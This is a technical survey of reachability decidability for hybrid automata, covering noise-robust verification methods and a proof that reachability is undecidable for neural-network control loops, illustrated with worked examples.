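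This step requires decoupling. The possible values form a box, with one interval for each variable. A guard such as x < y would cut the box diagonally, leaving a shape that lower and upper bounds on each variable can't describe.

The extra clock handles infinite and strict bounds. For example, if x starts at 3 and can rise at any rate of at least 1, its upper bound becomes infinite as soon as any time has passed, and the clock detects that moment.

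The bounds have exact constant rates, so rescaling turns them into clocks. A bound that rises at 3 cm/s becomes a clock if we measure it in units of 3 cm, and a guard at 20 cm becomes a guard at 20/3. This rescaling requires initialization because a timed automaton can't multiply a clock's value. If the rate dropped from 3 to 1 cm/s without a reset, the rescaled value would have to triple at the jump.

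Variables with rate 0 become stopped clocks, which a timed automaton doesn't allow either. But in an initialized automaton, the jump that stops a clock also resets it to one of finitely many constants, so the mode can record the value. Without initialization, the clock could stop at any of infinitely many values.

The translation increases the number of modes exponentially, but the search's memory use grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the problem stays in PSPACE. The translation is also useful in practice because, after a quick preprocessing step, symbolic execution halts on every initialized rectangular automaton.

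Henzinger and colleagues also show how to decide whether such an automaton has an infinite run, provided that its initial values, rates and resets are bounded. The bounds are needed because, without them, an automaton can have runs of every finite length but no infinite run. This happens, for example, when a clock can start at any value of 0 or less and a jump is available once per second until the clock becomes positive. The clock can start low enough to allow any finite number of jumps, but it always becomes positive eventually.

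### O-minimal automata and inexact counters

Another way to stop a variable from storing a counter is to reset all variables at every jump, giving each a new value from a fixed set that doesn't depend on its old value. O-minimal automata work this way, and Mysore and Pnueli list them among the decidable classes in *Refining the Undecidability Frontier of Hybrid Automata*. This restriction allows the variables to follow much richer laws than constant rates.

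After a jump, the system's possible futures depend only on which jump it was. For each ordered pair of jumps, the algorithm checks whether the system can flow from a value the first jump can assign to a state where the second can occur. Ten jumps require at most 100 checks, and the results form a finite graph. For example, suppose a tank that leaks by the law ẋ = −0.2x refills to between 20 and 22 cm at each jump, and the next jump happens at 10 cm. A level of 20 cm falls to 10 cm after about 3.5 seconds, so the second jump can follow the first.

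The name refers to the requirement that any set of real numbers definable by the formulas for the flows and guards consist of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials and exponentials meet this requirement, but the sine function over unlimited time does not, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. A system that oscillates forever is therefore excluded. The algorithm must also be able to answer the question for each pair of jumps. A theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees this for polynomials, but for exponentials in general it depends on an unproven conjecture, discussed below.

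Full resets are a high price for a physical model. Switching off a heater doesn't change the temperature of the room.

Balasubramanian, Hague and colleagues (2025), in *General Decidability Results for Systems with Continuous Counters*, study inexact counters, for which an instruction to add 1 may add any positive fraction of 1 instead. They prove that a finite automaton can recognize exactly which sequences of instructions lead from one set of counter values to another. Reachability therefore stays decidable when such counters are added to many other decidable models. The researchers say timed automata were the only other kind of infinite-state system known to have this property. But the finite automaton can be far larger than a region graph, because no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds its size.

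### Between two and three dimensions

Asarin and Schneider looked for a class between planar systems with piecewise-constant derivatives, for which reachability is decidable, and three-dimensional ones, for which it is not. In their hierarchical planar systems, the regions can overlap, and a jump can replace a variable x by ax + b. They proved that this class is equivalent to one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps. Such a map divides part of the number line into intervals and applies one rule of the form ax + b in each. The reachability problem is to decide whether repeatedly applying the map ever takes a given starting point to a given target.

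Mysore and Pnueli use the example of the tent map, which sends x to 2x if x is below 1/2, and to 2 − 2x if x is between 1/2 and 1. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.4 again, so it never reaches 0.6. Reachability is easy to decide from any fraction, because doubling never makes the denominator larger, so the sequence must eventually repeat. With a slope of 3/2, the denominators can grow forever and the sequence may never repeat.

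A planar system can compute such a map by using one variable as a timer for the other. Suppose q holds x = 0.8 and falls to 0 at rate 1, which takes 0.8 time units. Meanwhile p falls from 2 at rate 2, so it ends at 0.4, the next value of the tent map. The variables then swap roles. Mysore and Pnueli show that jumps that only add a constant to a variable are enough for this computation. They also show that the problem becomes undecidable if the system can test whether a number is whole. A single variable with the value 2ᵐ·3ⁿ can then store both counters of a two-counter machine, since m is positive exactly when half the value is whole.

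Whether reachability is decidable for one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps was open when Mysore and Pnueli wrote in 2005. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) gives an algorithm for two-interval maps that never send two points to the same place. This excludes the tent map, which sends both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4. According to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), the general one-dimensional problem was still open even for two intervals, and the two-dimensional version is undecidable.

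### A time limit is not enough

Real systems run for a finite time, so one can ask what an automaton can reach within T time units. This time limit doesn't limit the number of jumps, since a run can make a thousand jumps in a microsecond. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues prove that the time-bounded problem is decidable for some rectangular automata and undecidable for others.

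Reachability within a time limit is decidable if no rate is negative, even without initialization. Automata with stopwatches meet this condition, although reachability without a time limit is undecidable for them. For example, an algorithm can decide whether the previous section's gas burner can leak for more than 3 of its first 60 seconds.

The algorithm for time-bounded reachability shortens runs. Any run that lasts at most T time units has a counterpart that ends in the same state and has fewer jumps than some computable bound. The algorithm therefore only needs to check runs within that bound, which linear inequalities can describe. Regions don't help here. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) gives a small automaton that reaches the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in the same mode, each by exactly one run.

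Suppose a run goes through the same cycle of modes twice and spends 0.1 time units in one mode on the first pass and 0.2 on the second. The shortened run leaves out the second pass and spends 0.3 time units in that mode on the first. The total time in each mode stays the same, and so does the total change in each variable that the run doesn't reset. To handle resets, the proof cuts the run into short pieces and keeps each variable's first and last reset in a piece at their original times.

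If rates can be negative, merging two passes could still push a variable past a limit partway through. For example, if a variable rises by 0.4 and then falls by 0.4 on each pass, it rises by 0.8 in the merged pass before it falls. This can't happen with non-negative rates, because a variable that never falls between resets is highest at the end.

Jumps that require a variable to have an exact value need separate treatment. After some preparation, each such jump requires a variable to rise from 0 to 1, which takes time. With three variables, a maximum rate of 2 and a limit of 10 time units, a run can contain at most 60 of these jumps.

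The 2012 paper improves the bound on the length of the shortened runs and shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. An algorithm may have to guess and check a run with exponentially many jumps, so the problem is probably much harder than reachability for timed automata.

The problem is undecidable for rectangular automata with rates of both signs, and for initialized automata with positive constant rates if guards can compare two variables. In both cases, the automaton can simulate any halting computation of a two-counter machine, however long, within the time limit. Limiting the number of jumps as well makes reachability decidable for linear hybrid automata, as a later section explains.

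### Linear differential equations without jumps

For hybrid systems with linear dynamics, exact answers are hard to get even with a single mode and no jumps. Dantam and Pouly (2021) do report, in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a system ẋ = Ax that starts at one exact state ever reaches another. But a typical safety requirement, such as keeping a temperature below 80 degrees, concerns reaching any state where the temperature is 80, whatever the values of the other variables.

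This leads to the continuous Skolem problem. *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2015) defines it as the problem of deciding whether a given solution of a linear differential equation equals zero at some time in a given interval. Here the solution would be the temperature minus 80.

On a finite interval, a precise enough calculation will find a change of sign if the function crosses zero, and will also show if the function stays away from zero. The difficult case is a function that touches zero without crossing it, because no finite precision can distinguish this from a function that comes very close to zero without reaching it.

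Chonev and colleagues prove that the problem on a finite interval is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. As *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) states it, the conjecture is that if n complex numbers a₁, …, aₙ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then at least n of the numbers a₁, …, aₙ, e^a₁, …, e^aₙ are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Roughly, this means that exponentials satisfy only the obvious algebraic equations. If this is true, an algorithm can use algebra to find the cases where a function touches zero. Most experts believe the conjecture, but it is a major open problem in number theory.

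Over unlimited time, even the conjecture isn't known to make the problem decidable. For example, the function t²(2 − cos t − cos(∛2·t)) − c, where t ≥ 10 and c is a small positive constant, solves a linear differential equation. It is usually positive and dips when both cosines are close to 1, which happens when t is near both a multiple of 2π and a multiple of 2π/∛2. Whether a late dip reaches zero depends on how closely some fraction k/m approximates ∛2. Chonev and colleagues prove that an algorithm for all functions with two or more independent frequencies would let us compute how well fractions approximate any real algebraic number, which would be a major advance in number theory.

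Dantam and Pouly add an input to the system, such as a motor whose force can vary within limits, and ask whether some choice of input steers the system from the origin to a given state. Approximating the set of reachable states more and more closely eventually settles this, unless the target lies exactly on the set's boundary. In one of their examples, two variables decay at rates 1 and √2, and the boundary involves the expression t^√2. By a theorem from number theory, a rational number other than 0 or 1 raised to the power √2 is never a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. So, apart from a few special points, a target with rational coordinates can't lie on the boundary, and the problem is decidable. In many other cases, Dantam and Pouly again need Schanuel's conjecture. With a time limit, they don't need it in two dimensions, but they still do in general.

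In the discrete-time version, a fixed matrix multiplies the state at each step. Deciding whether the state ever reaches a given hyperplane is then equivalent to the Skolem problem, the problem of deciding whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a zero. Each term of such a sequence is a fixed linear combination of the previous d terms, where d is the order, so the Fibonacci numbers have order 2. Apart from degenerate cases, a sequence contains only finitely many zeros, but *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) points out that no known proof of this gives a way to find them.

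The Skolem Problem has been open for almost a century. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, dealt with the last remaining case of order 4. Order 5 was still open in September 2026, according to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026). Most recently, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell showed that the whole problem is decidable if Cramér's conjecture about gaps between primes is true, as *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) reports.

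The table below collects these results. It refers to reachability without a time limit unless it mentions one.

| Class | Reachability | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Decidable | PSPACE-complete | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Initialized rectangular automata | Decidable | PSPACE-complete | Henzinger and colleagues |
| O-minimal automata | Decidable for polynomials; conditional for exponentials | Depends on the formulas | Mysore and Pnueli |
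| Piecewise-constant derivatives, 2 dimensions | Decidable | – | Mysore and Pnueli |
| Piecewise-constant derivatives, 3 dimensions | Undecidable | – | Mysore and Pnueli |
| Hierarchical planar systems | Open in 2025 | – | *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* |
| Rectangular, non-negative rates, time limit | Decidable | NEXPTIME-complete | Brihaye and colleagues |
| Rectangular, rates of both signs, time limit | Undecidable | – | Brihaye and colleagues |
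| ẋ = Ax, exact target state | Decidable | Polynomial time | Dantam and Pouly |
| ẋ = Ax, hyperplane, time limit | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | – | Chonev and colleagues |
| ẋ = Ax, hyperplane | Open in 2021 | – | Dantam and Pouly |
| Discrete-time linear system, hyperplane | Decidable up to order 4; order 5 open in September 2026 | – | *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* |

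### Where real control systems fall

Few real control systems probably fall inside the decidable classes if the model must describe the physical process exactly. These classes best fit systems in which only timing matters, such as communication protocols. Rectangular automata can also handle clocks that run slightly fast or slow. But a scheduler that interrupts tasks and resumes them later needs stopwatches, and one stopwatch is enough to make reachability undecidable.

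Even simple models of moving objects tend to fall outside the constant-rate classes. One of Dantam and Pouly's examples is a car on a straight road with a booster at each end. The car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which is itself a variable. Another is a vehicle suspension, modelled as a mass on a spring with a damper, in which the rates depend on both position and speed. Without switching, these are the linear systems of the previous subsection, and a controller with several modes makes them harder to analyse.

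Traffic models also break the rule against comparing variables. In *Decidability of Verification of Safety Properties of Spatial Families*, Damm, Horbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans (2016) model cars on a two-lane highway, where each car approaches the car ahead or falls back depending on the difference between their positions. They still get a decidable problem, for any number of cars, by asking the narrower question of whether every flow and every jump preserves a given safety condition. Under suitable assumptions, they need to check this only for small groups of neighbouring cars.

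Outside the decidable classes, a failed search is hard to interpret. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes this problem for software that plans the actions of robots and other hybrid systems. If the planner finds no plan, the user can't tell whether none exists or whether the planner failed because the general problem is undecidable.

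## Does the result depend on infinite precision?

The undecidability proof stores a counter of any size in a bounded clock, so the clock values for large counts are too close together for any physical device to tell apart. Fränzle, Chen and Kröger (2019), in *In Memory of Oded Maler*, state the general objection that any encoding of all the integers in a bounded range has values that accumulate somewhere, so the smallest amount of noise destroys it. An encoding that keeps the values apart needs a variable with unlimited range, which a robot or a water tank also lacks.

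This objection defeats one proof, but another proof might survive noise. Whether one does depends on what exactly the noise can do.

The crudest remedy is to round the variables. If every variable of the two-counter automaton is a multiple of 0.001, each mode has about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, and searching this finite graph settles reachability in principle. But the answer applies to the rounded model, which may behave differently from the original. *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* (Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza, 2013) discusses a subtler version called ε-semantics, in which a set of states counts only if it contains a ball of radius ε. If the variables are bounded, the search always halts, because the sets of new states eventually become too small to contain such a ball. The states it leaves out may include bad ones, so a search that finds no bad state doesn't prove the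 original system safe.

### Noise that adds runs

Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, gives a method that does prove the original system safe, by comparing it with a noisy version of itself. In the noisy version, as Casagrande and colleagues restate it, a flow that could end at some state can end anywhere less than ε away from it, while the jumps stay exact. This noise only adds runs, so if the noisy automaton is safe, the original is too.

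Suppose all variables stay within a bounded range. The procedure collects the states that the noisy automaton can reach. After each round, it checks whether an exact step, without noise, leads out of the collected set. If none does, the set contains every state that the original automaton can reach, and the procedure stops. If an exact step leads to a new state y, the next round adds y and everything less than ε away from it, so any later new state must be at least ε from y. A bounded range has room for only finitely many points that far apart (401 between −100 and 100 if ε is 0.5), so the procedure always halts.

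In an example from Casagrande and colleagues, a variable starts at 10 and can fall in each round to any value above a quarter of its current value. Exact symbolic execution never finishes, because every round adds values closer to 0. With ε = 0.5, the noisy version finishes after three rounds, and the set it computes extends from a little below 0 to a little above 10. This proves that the variable never reaches −1. Proving that it never reaches −0.1 requires repeating the calculation with a smaller ε, such as 0.05.

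But if the bad state is 0, the variable never reaches it without noise, since a quarter of a positive number is positive. With noise, however small, it can, because once the variable is below ε, a single disturbance can take it to 0. A safe system is robust if it stays safe under some positive level of noise, and fragile if it doesn't. An unsafe system stays unsafe under noise, so it also counts as robust.

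One doesn't need to know the right ε in advance, because one can halve ε after each inconclusive attempt and run symbolic execution alongside to catch the unsafe systems. This gives the correct answer in finite time for every robust system and fails only on fragile ones. Fränzle proves this for linear and polynomial hybrid systems and calls the fragile cases "pathological, practically uninteresting". Fränzle adds that safety becomes fully decidable if one also ignores low-probability effects of noise, as models of digital circuits do.

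The objection to the two-counter proof therefore has some merit. Some of the automata that simulate non-halting programs must be fragile, since otherwise Fränzle's procedure would solve the halting problem.

### Tubes of runs

In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) reject the idea that undecidability comes from infinite precision. They define robustness differently, by comparing the times of events. If two runs have the same events in the same order, the distance between them is the largest difference between the times of corresponding events. For example, events at times 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 0.3 from the same events at times 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3.

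A tube is a set of runs that contains, along with each run, all runs sufficiently close to it. An automaton accepts a tube if the runs it allows come arbitrarily close to every run in the tube. A mode is robustly reachable if all the runs in some accepted tube lead to it. If the only way into a mode is a jump with the guard x = 1, the mode isn't robustly reachable, because the slightest delay makes the guard false. The mode can be robustly reachable if the guard is 1 < x < 2 instead.

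The old two-counter automaton fails this test because it has essentially one run, in which every jump happens at an exact time. Henzinger and Raskin therefore build a new one from open rectangular automata. In these automata, the intervals for initial values, guards, resets and rates all exclude their endpoints, so no guard can require a variable to be exactly 2 and no mode can fix its rate at exactly 1.

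The new automaton represents a counter by the delays between a signal and two events that follow it. If the counter is 0, both delays must be between 1/2 and 1 time unit. After an increment, the next two delays must lie strictly between half the first delay and half the second. For example, if the delays are 0.6 and 0.9, the next two must lie between 0.3 and 0.45. If those are 0.33 and 0.42, the two after another increment must lie between 0.165 and 0.21. A decrement doubles the limits instead of halving them. However narrow the window becomes, it always has room for two more events, and the windows for different counter values never overlap.

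The automaton can enforce these limits without any exact rates. Let d be the first delay. A variable x is above d when the next signal comes, and then falls at a rate below 2. The first event may occur only when x is below 0, so it comes more than d/2 after the signal. For the upper limit, another variable starts below the second delay, falls at a rate above 2 and must still be above 0 when the second event occurs.

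If the program halts, the automaton has a run that tolerates a small error at every event, so a tube of runs reaches the final mode. If the program doesn't halt, no run reaches that mode. Reachability is therefore undecidable for open rectangular automata, and robust reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata in general. For timed automata, both ordinary and robust reachability are decidable.

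### Why the two answers differ

Fränzle's noise adds runs to the system, while tubes remove runs that succeed only by exact timing. More importantly, Fränzle's noise has the same size ε at every step, however long the run lasts, and the errors can add up. A tube only has to tolerate *some* error, which can be as small as its runs require. After 50 increments, the two events must fall in a window less than 10⁻¹⁵ time units wide. No real clock is that precise, but the width is greater than zero, which satisfies the definition. The automaton can therefore still store a counter of any size.

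Fränzle's version seems more relevant to safety. The noise in a real sensor doesn't shrink as the system runs, and an engineer wants to know whether that noise can push the system into a bad state. Henzinger and Raskin show that banning exact comparisons and exact rates from the modelling language is not enough to make reachability decidable.

### Noise that tends to zero

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, study reachability as the noise approaches zero. They call a state y reachable from x in the perturbed sense if, for every ε > 0, some run with noise below ε leads from x to y. In the example above, 0 is reachable from 10 in this sense, although the system without noise never reaches it.

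Their simplest case is a Turing machine in which, before each step, noise may change any symbols more than n cells from the head. Symbols stored that far away are unreliable, so only the 2n + 1 cells around the head matter. With ten control states, three possible symbols per cell and n = 2, this leaves 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 configurations, and an algorithm can search them all.

A similar argument works for piecewise-affine maps. The algorithm divides the bounded state space into cubes of side δ and links one cube to another if a step takes some point of the first to within δ of the second. If no path leads from the cube of x to the cube of y, then y is unreachable even with noise of size δ. Conversely, if y is unreachable for some positive level of noise, no path remains once the cubes are small enough. The algorithm tries smaller and smaller cubes, so it halts if y is unreachable for some positive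 level of noise and runs forever otherwise. Asarin and Bouajjani prove the same for linear hybrid automata, and for systems with piecewise-constant derivatives if a minimum time separates two visits to the same region.

This is the reverse of ordinary reachability, where symbolic execution halts when the target is reachable. Perturbed reachability is also undecidable. The proof takes a system that simulates a program and adds a variable h, which starts at 2 and stays there without noise. A run reaches the target if h falls to 1, and fails if the program halts first. With noise ε, h can fall by almost ε per step, so it needs a little more than 1/ε steps to reach 1. If the program never halts, h has time to reach 1 however small ε is. If the program halts after 500 steps, noise below 1/500 can't bring h down to 1 in time, and small enough noise doesn't disrupt the simulation either. The target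 is therefore reachable in the perturbed sense exactly when the program never halts.

Infinitesimal noise alone therefore doesn't make reachability decidable. It only changes which answer an algorithm can confirm, from "reachable" to "unreachable". For a robust system, however, ordinary and perturbed reachability coincide, so if both algorithms run side by side, one of them will halt. Asarin and Bouajjani reach the same conclusion as Fränzle for several other kinds of system.

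### Answers up to δ

Fränzle's procedure has to compute exact steps, which is possible for constant rates and polynomials but not for most differential equations. Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong, Edmund Clarke and others developed a method that needs only approximate ones. dReach, the tool that implements it for hybrid systems, appeared in 2015.

The method represents a run of limited length from an initial state to a bad one as a set of equations and inequalities. The user chooses a number δ > 0, and the solver shows either that these constraints have no solution or that they have one after each is relaxed by δ. For example, relaxing x = 20 gives 20 − δ ≤ x ≤ 20 + δ, and relaxing x ≥ 30 gives x ≥ 30 − δ. If the constraints have no solution, the system is safe up to the chosen length. If the relaxed constraints have a solution, the system is unsafe under a perturbation of size δ, but the original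 system may still be safe.

The water level in the tank from the first section never rises above 26 cm. Suppose any level of 26.05 cm or more is unsafe. The tank is safe, but with δ = 0.1 the relaxed condition for an unsafe level is x ≥ 25.95, and the run that fills the tank to 26 cm satisfies it. The solver may therefore report that the tank is unsafe under a perturbation of size 0.1. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed condition is x ≥ 26.049, and the level stays below 26.01 cm even if we also relax the rates, the valve delay and the switching point. The relaxed constraints have no solution, so the solver must report that the tank is safe.

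If we instead call any level above 26 cm bad, the tank is still safe, but the relaxed constraints have a solution for every δ, so no choice of δ guarantees a proof of safety.

The problem is decidable because the two answers overlap, so a calculation with a small enough error can always establish at least one of them without deciding which side of an exact boundary the system is on. In the previous section's hard case, where a temperature might touch 80 degrees without crossing it, the solver only has to find and report that the temperature comes within δ of 80.

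Fränzle and colleagues consider the method complete for practical purposes if the aim is safety with a tolerance for noise, over a bounded number of steps. It can still be slow. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say one difficulty is deciding how to subdivide a large state space when searching for a bad run. dReach also depends on other reachability tools to approximate solutions to the differential equations.

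### Ratschan's quasi-decidability

Stefan Ratschan's alternative, quasi-decidability, doesn't require the user to choose a δ. A problem is quasi-decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct answer on every robust instance, though it may run forever on fragile ones. Fränzle's procedure, run with ever smaller ε, already meets this definition for linear and polynomial systems, and Ratschan proved in 2014 that safety is quasi-decidable for non-linear hybrid systems.

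The tool HSolver, by Ratschan and Zhikun She, works in roughly this way. It divides the state space into cells and builds a finite graph with an edge wherever the system might get from one cell to another. If the graph has no path to a bad cell, the system is safe for all time. If there is a path, it may be an artefact of the coarse division, so HSolver refines the cells and repeats the check.

If the tank's limit is 26.05 cm, a quasi-decision procedure eventually proves the tank safe, and nobody has to guess that 0.1 is too coarse. If every level above 26 cm is bad, the procedure may never stop, though any answer it does return is correct. A solver with a fixed δ always returns an answer, but that answer may be ambiguous.

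### Strict inequalities in place of a margin

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, avoid numerical margins. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements. A system in this logic is a program built from assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. A reachability statement is true if *some* execution of the program ends in a state with a given property, and a safety statement is true if *every* execution does.

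A proof calculus is complete if every true statement has a proof. No sound calculus is complete for the whole logic, and earlier completeness theorems for it assumed an oracle for an undecidable problem or covered only restricted systems. Abou El Wafa and Platzer instead restrict where strict and non-strict inequalities may appear in a formula. In a strict formula, claims use > and assumptions use ≥. More precisely, strict inequalities appear only under an even number of negations and non-strict ones only under an odd number, counting a safety statement as a negation. A non-strict formula follows the opposite rule, so the negation of a strict formula is non-strict.

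The same rule applies to the programs, so in a strict reachability statement a controller can't test whether x = 20, but it can test whether 19.9 < x < 20.1. Abou El Wafa and Platzer argue that this restriction matters little in practice, because no controller can check infinitely many decimal places.

The rule ensures that the set of states satisfying a strict formula is open, so around every such state there is some margin within which the formula stays true. For example, if x > 0 holds, it still holds after a small enough change in x, whereas −x² ≥ x² holds only at x = 0 and fails after any change in x. The size of the margin does not have to appear in the formula.

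Openness makes the calculus complete by simplifying true statements step by step:

- If a formula says that a suitable number exists, the suitable numbers form an open set, which contains a fraction that the proof can write down. For 2 < x² < 2.1, the fraction 1.42 works. The equation x² = 2 has no such solution, and the rule excludes it.
- If a loop eventually reaches the target, a fixed number of repetitions is enough for all starting values in a closed, bounded range. Suppose a loop doubles x and the target is x > 1. From any start between 0.01 and 1, seven doublings are enough. If x could start anywhere above 0, no fixed number would be.
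- A differential equation becomes a loop of small straight steps, by a method due to Euler. The approximation has an error, but because the target is open, small enough steps still end inside it.

This leaves ordinary real arithmetic, which is decidable. The second step uses compactness, the theorem that if growing open sets together cover a closed, bounded set, one of them already covers it. Variables that stand for "any value" must therefore have bounded ranges, but the loops and differential equations in a reachability statement can run without a time limit.

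Every true strict reachability sentence therefore has a proof, and a systematic search will find it. The proof applies to the exact system, without a tolerance δ. Symbolic execution could already confirm reachability for linear hybrid automata, so the theorem's benefit is that it covers far more general differential equations, whose rates can be any polynomials in the variables. The theorem is consistent with Henzinger and Raskin's because the search may run forever if the target is unreachable.

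The complete fragment's main limitation is that it can express safety only for programs that have no loops and whose differential equations run for a bounded time in a bounded space. A controller that reads a sensor once a second for as long as the system is on runs in a loop, so the fragment can't express the claim that the tank it controls never overflows.

A loop that starts at x = 0 and repeatedly adds 1 reaches every natural number, so a safety statement about the loop can make a claim about all natural numbers, such as that a given polynomial equation has no solution among them. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can confirm all true claims of this kind. Strict inequalities don't help, because a polynomial with integer coefficients has an integer value at every natural number. If that value isn't 0, it is at least 1 away from 0, so a true claim already holds with a margin. Fränzle's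 theorem avoids this problem by requiring bounded variables and allowing noise to disturb every step.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer leave robust safety and an implementation in KeYmaera X to future work. Their theorem also gives no way to predict how long the search for a proof will take.

### Recognizing a robust system

Most of these positive results help only if the system is robust. Engineers might reasonably expect theirs to be, since a design that is safe only without noise is a bad design. But a fragile model is not always a mistake. Casagrande and colleagues point out that robust automata can't naturally model multistable systems, which can settle into any of several stable states.

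Abou El Wafa and Platzer obtain a full decision procedure for reachability sentences that have only bounded quantifiers and are robustly true or robustly false. They add that it is generally difficult to know whether a given sentence is one of these.

No algorithm can decide whether a linear hybrid automaton with bounded variables is robust or fragile. If one existed, it could be combined with Fränzle's procedure to decide reachability, which is impossible. Fränzle's procedure would give the answer for robust automata, and fragile automata are safe by definition. So if a quasi-decision procedure is still running after a day, its user can't tell whether the system is fragile or has a smaller margin than the procedure has tried so far.

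## Does a neural-network controller make the problem undecidable by itself?

Yes. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability for neural-network control systems is undecidable even if the plant only returns the network's output as the next state. Simplifying the plant therefore does not make the problem decidable.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines. The state consists of the program counter pc (the current line number) and the counters c₀ and c₁. One pass through the network has to carry out one instruction. The plant copies the result back, so the loop runs the whole program.

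A network can easily add 1, so the counters can be ordinary integers and the proof doesn't need the clock arithmetic used for hybrid automata. The difficulty is that a feedforward network has no branches, so every neuron computes on every pass, regardless of which line the program has reached.

### A gadget for each instruction

Schilling and Zimmermann build a small sub-network, or gadget, for each line except STOP. All the gadgets run at once. The gadget for the current line carries out its instruction, and the others return the state unchanged.

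A gadget first tests whether the program is on its line. For line ℓ, the test is

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − pc)).

The two inner terms add up to the distance between pc and ℓ. If the distance is 0, then a = 1. Otherwise, since pc and ℓ are integers, the distance is at least 1, so a = 0.

The rest of the gadget uses a as a switch. These formulas produce the required outputs for instructions on counter c₀, and those for c₁ are analogous:

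| Instruction on line ℓ | New pc | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | pc + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, n) | pc + a + (n − ℓ − 1) · ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

If a = 0, every formula returns the old value. In DEC, the ReLU keeps the counter from falling below 0. In JZ, the term ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 if the program is on this line and c₀ is 0, and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the new pc is ℓ + 1 + (n − ℓ − 1) = n, the jump target. The factor n − ℓ − 1 is constant, so it can be a weight, and the network never has to multiply two variables.

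A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets. While the program is running, k − 2 of them return the old state and one returns the new state. The output layer adds the results and subtracts k − 2 copies of the old state, which leaves the new one. On the STOP line, all k − 1 gadgets return the old state, so the same subtraction leaves the state unchanged forever.

### A five-line program

Here is a program with k = 5:

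```
0: INC(0)
1: DEC(0)
2: JZ(0, 4)
3: INC(1)
4: STOP
```

The next table lists each gadget's output on each pass, with states written as (pc, c₀, c₁). The next state is the sum of these outputs minus three times the old state.

| Pass | Old state | Line 0 | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Sum | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
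| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |

On the third pass, the gadget for line 2 has a = 1 and c₀ = 0, so the new pc is 2 + 1 + (4 − 2 − 1) = 4. The program skips line 3 and halts.

In general, the initial state is (0, 0, 0) and the target set contains every state with pc = k − 1. The loop reaches the target exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would solve the halting problem.

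Like the clock automaton, the system has a single, predictable run. Neighbouring counter values are always 1 apart, unlike the clock values, but the counters need an unlimited range.

### How small the network can be

Schilling and Zimmermann's version needs only integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. A longer program makes these layers wider but does not add more. The formulas above fit into three hidden layers.

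A single hidden layer is also enough. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six hidden layers side by side as separate tracks in one wide layer. On each pass, every track computes one old layer, and its result goes through the plant to the next track. The old network has seven layers including its output layer, so seven passes of the new network compute one pass of the old one. When the number of passes is not a multiple of seven, a track might output numbers that happen to match the target. To rule this out, the state includes seven more numbers, which start as 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The 1 moves one place per pass, and a state counts as a target only when the 1 is back in first place. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

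Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, limit the width instead. They prove that reachability is undecidable for networks with at most four neurons per hidden layer and all values between 0 and 1, if the depth can grow with the program. They also observe that the network's size can stay fixed if it simulates a universal machine, which can run any program supplied as data. The program is then encoded in the initial state, and the weights never change. So there is a single network for which no algorithm can tell, for every initial state, whether the loop reaches the target.

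### Recurrent networks and decision trees

A plant that copies a network's outputs back to its inputs makes the network essentially recurrent. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already shown in 1991 that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, and Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded two-counter machines in recurrent ReLU networks in 1996. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore describe the value of their own encoding as mainly pedagogical.

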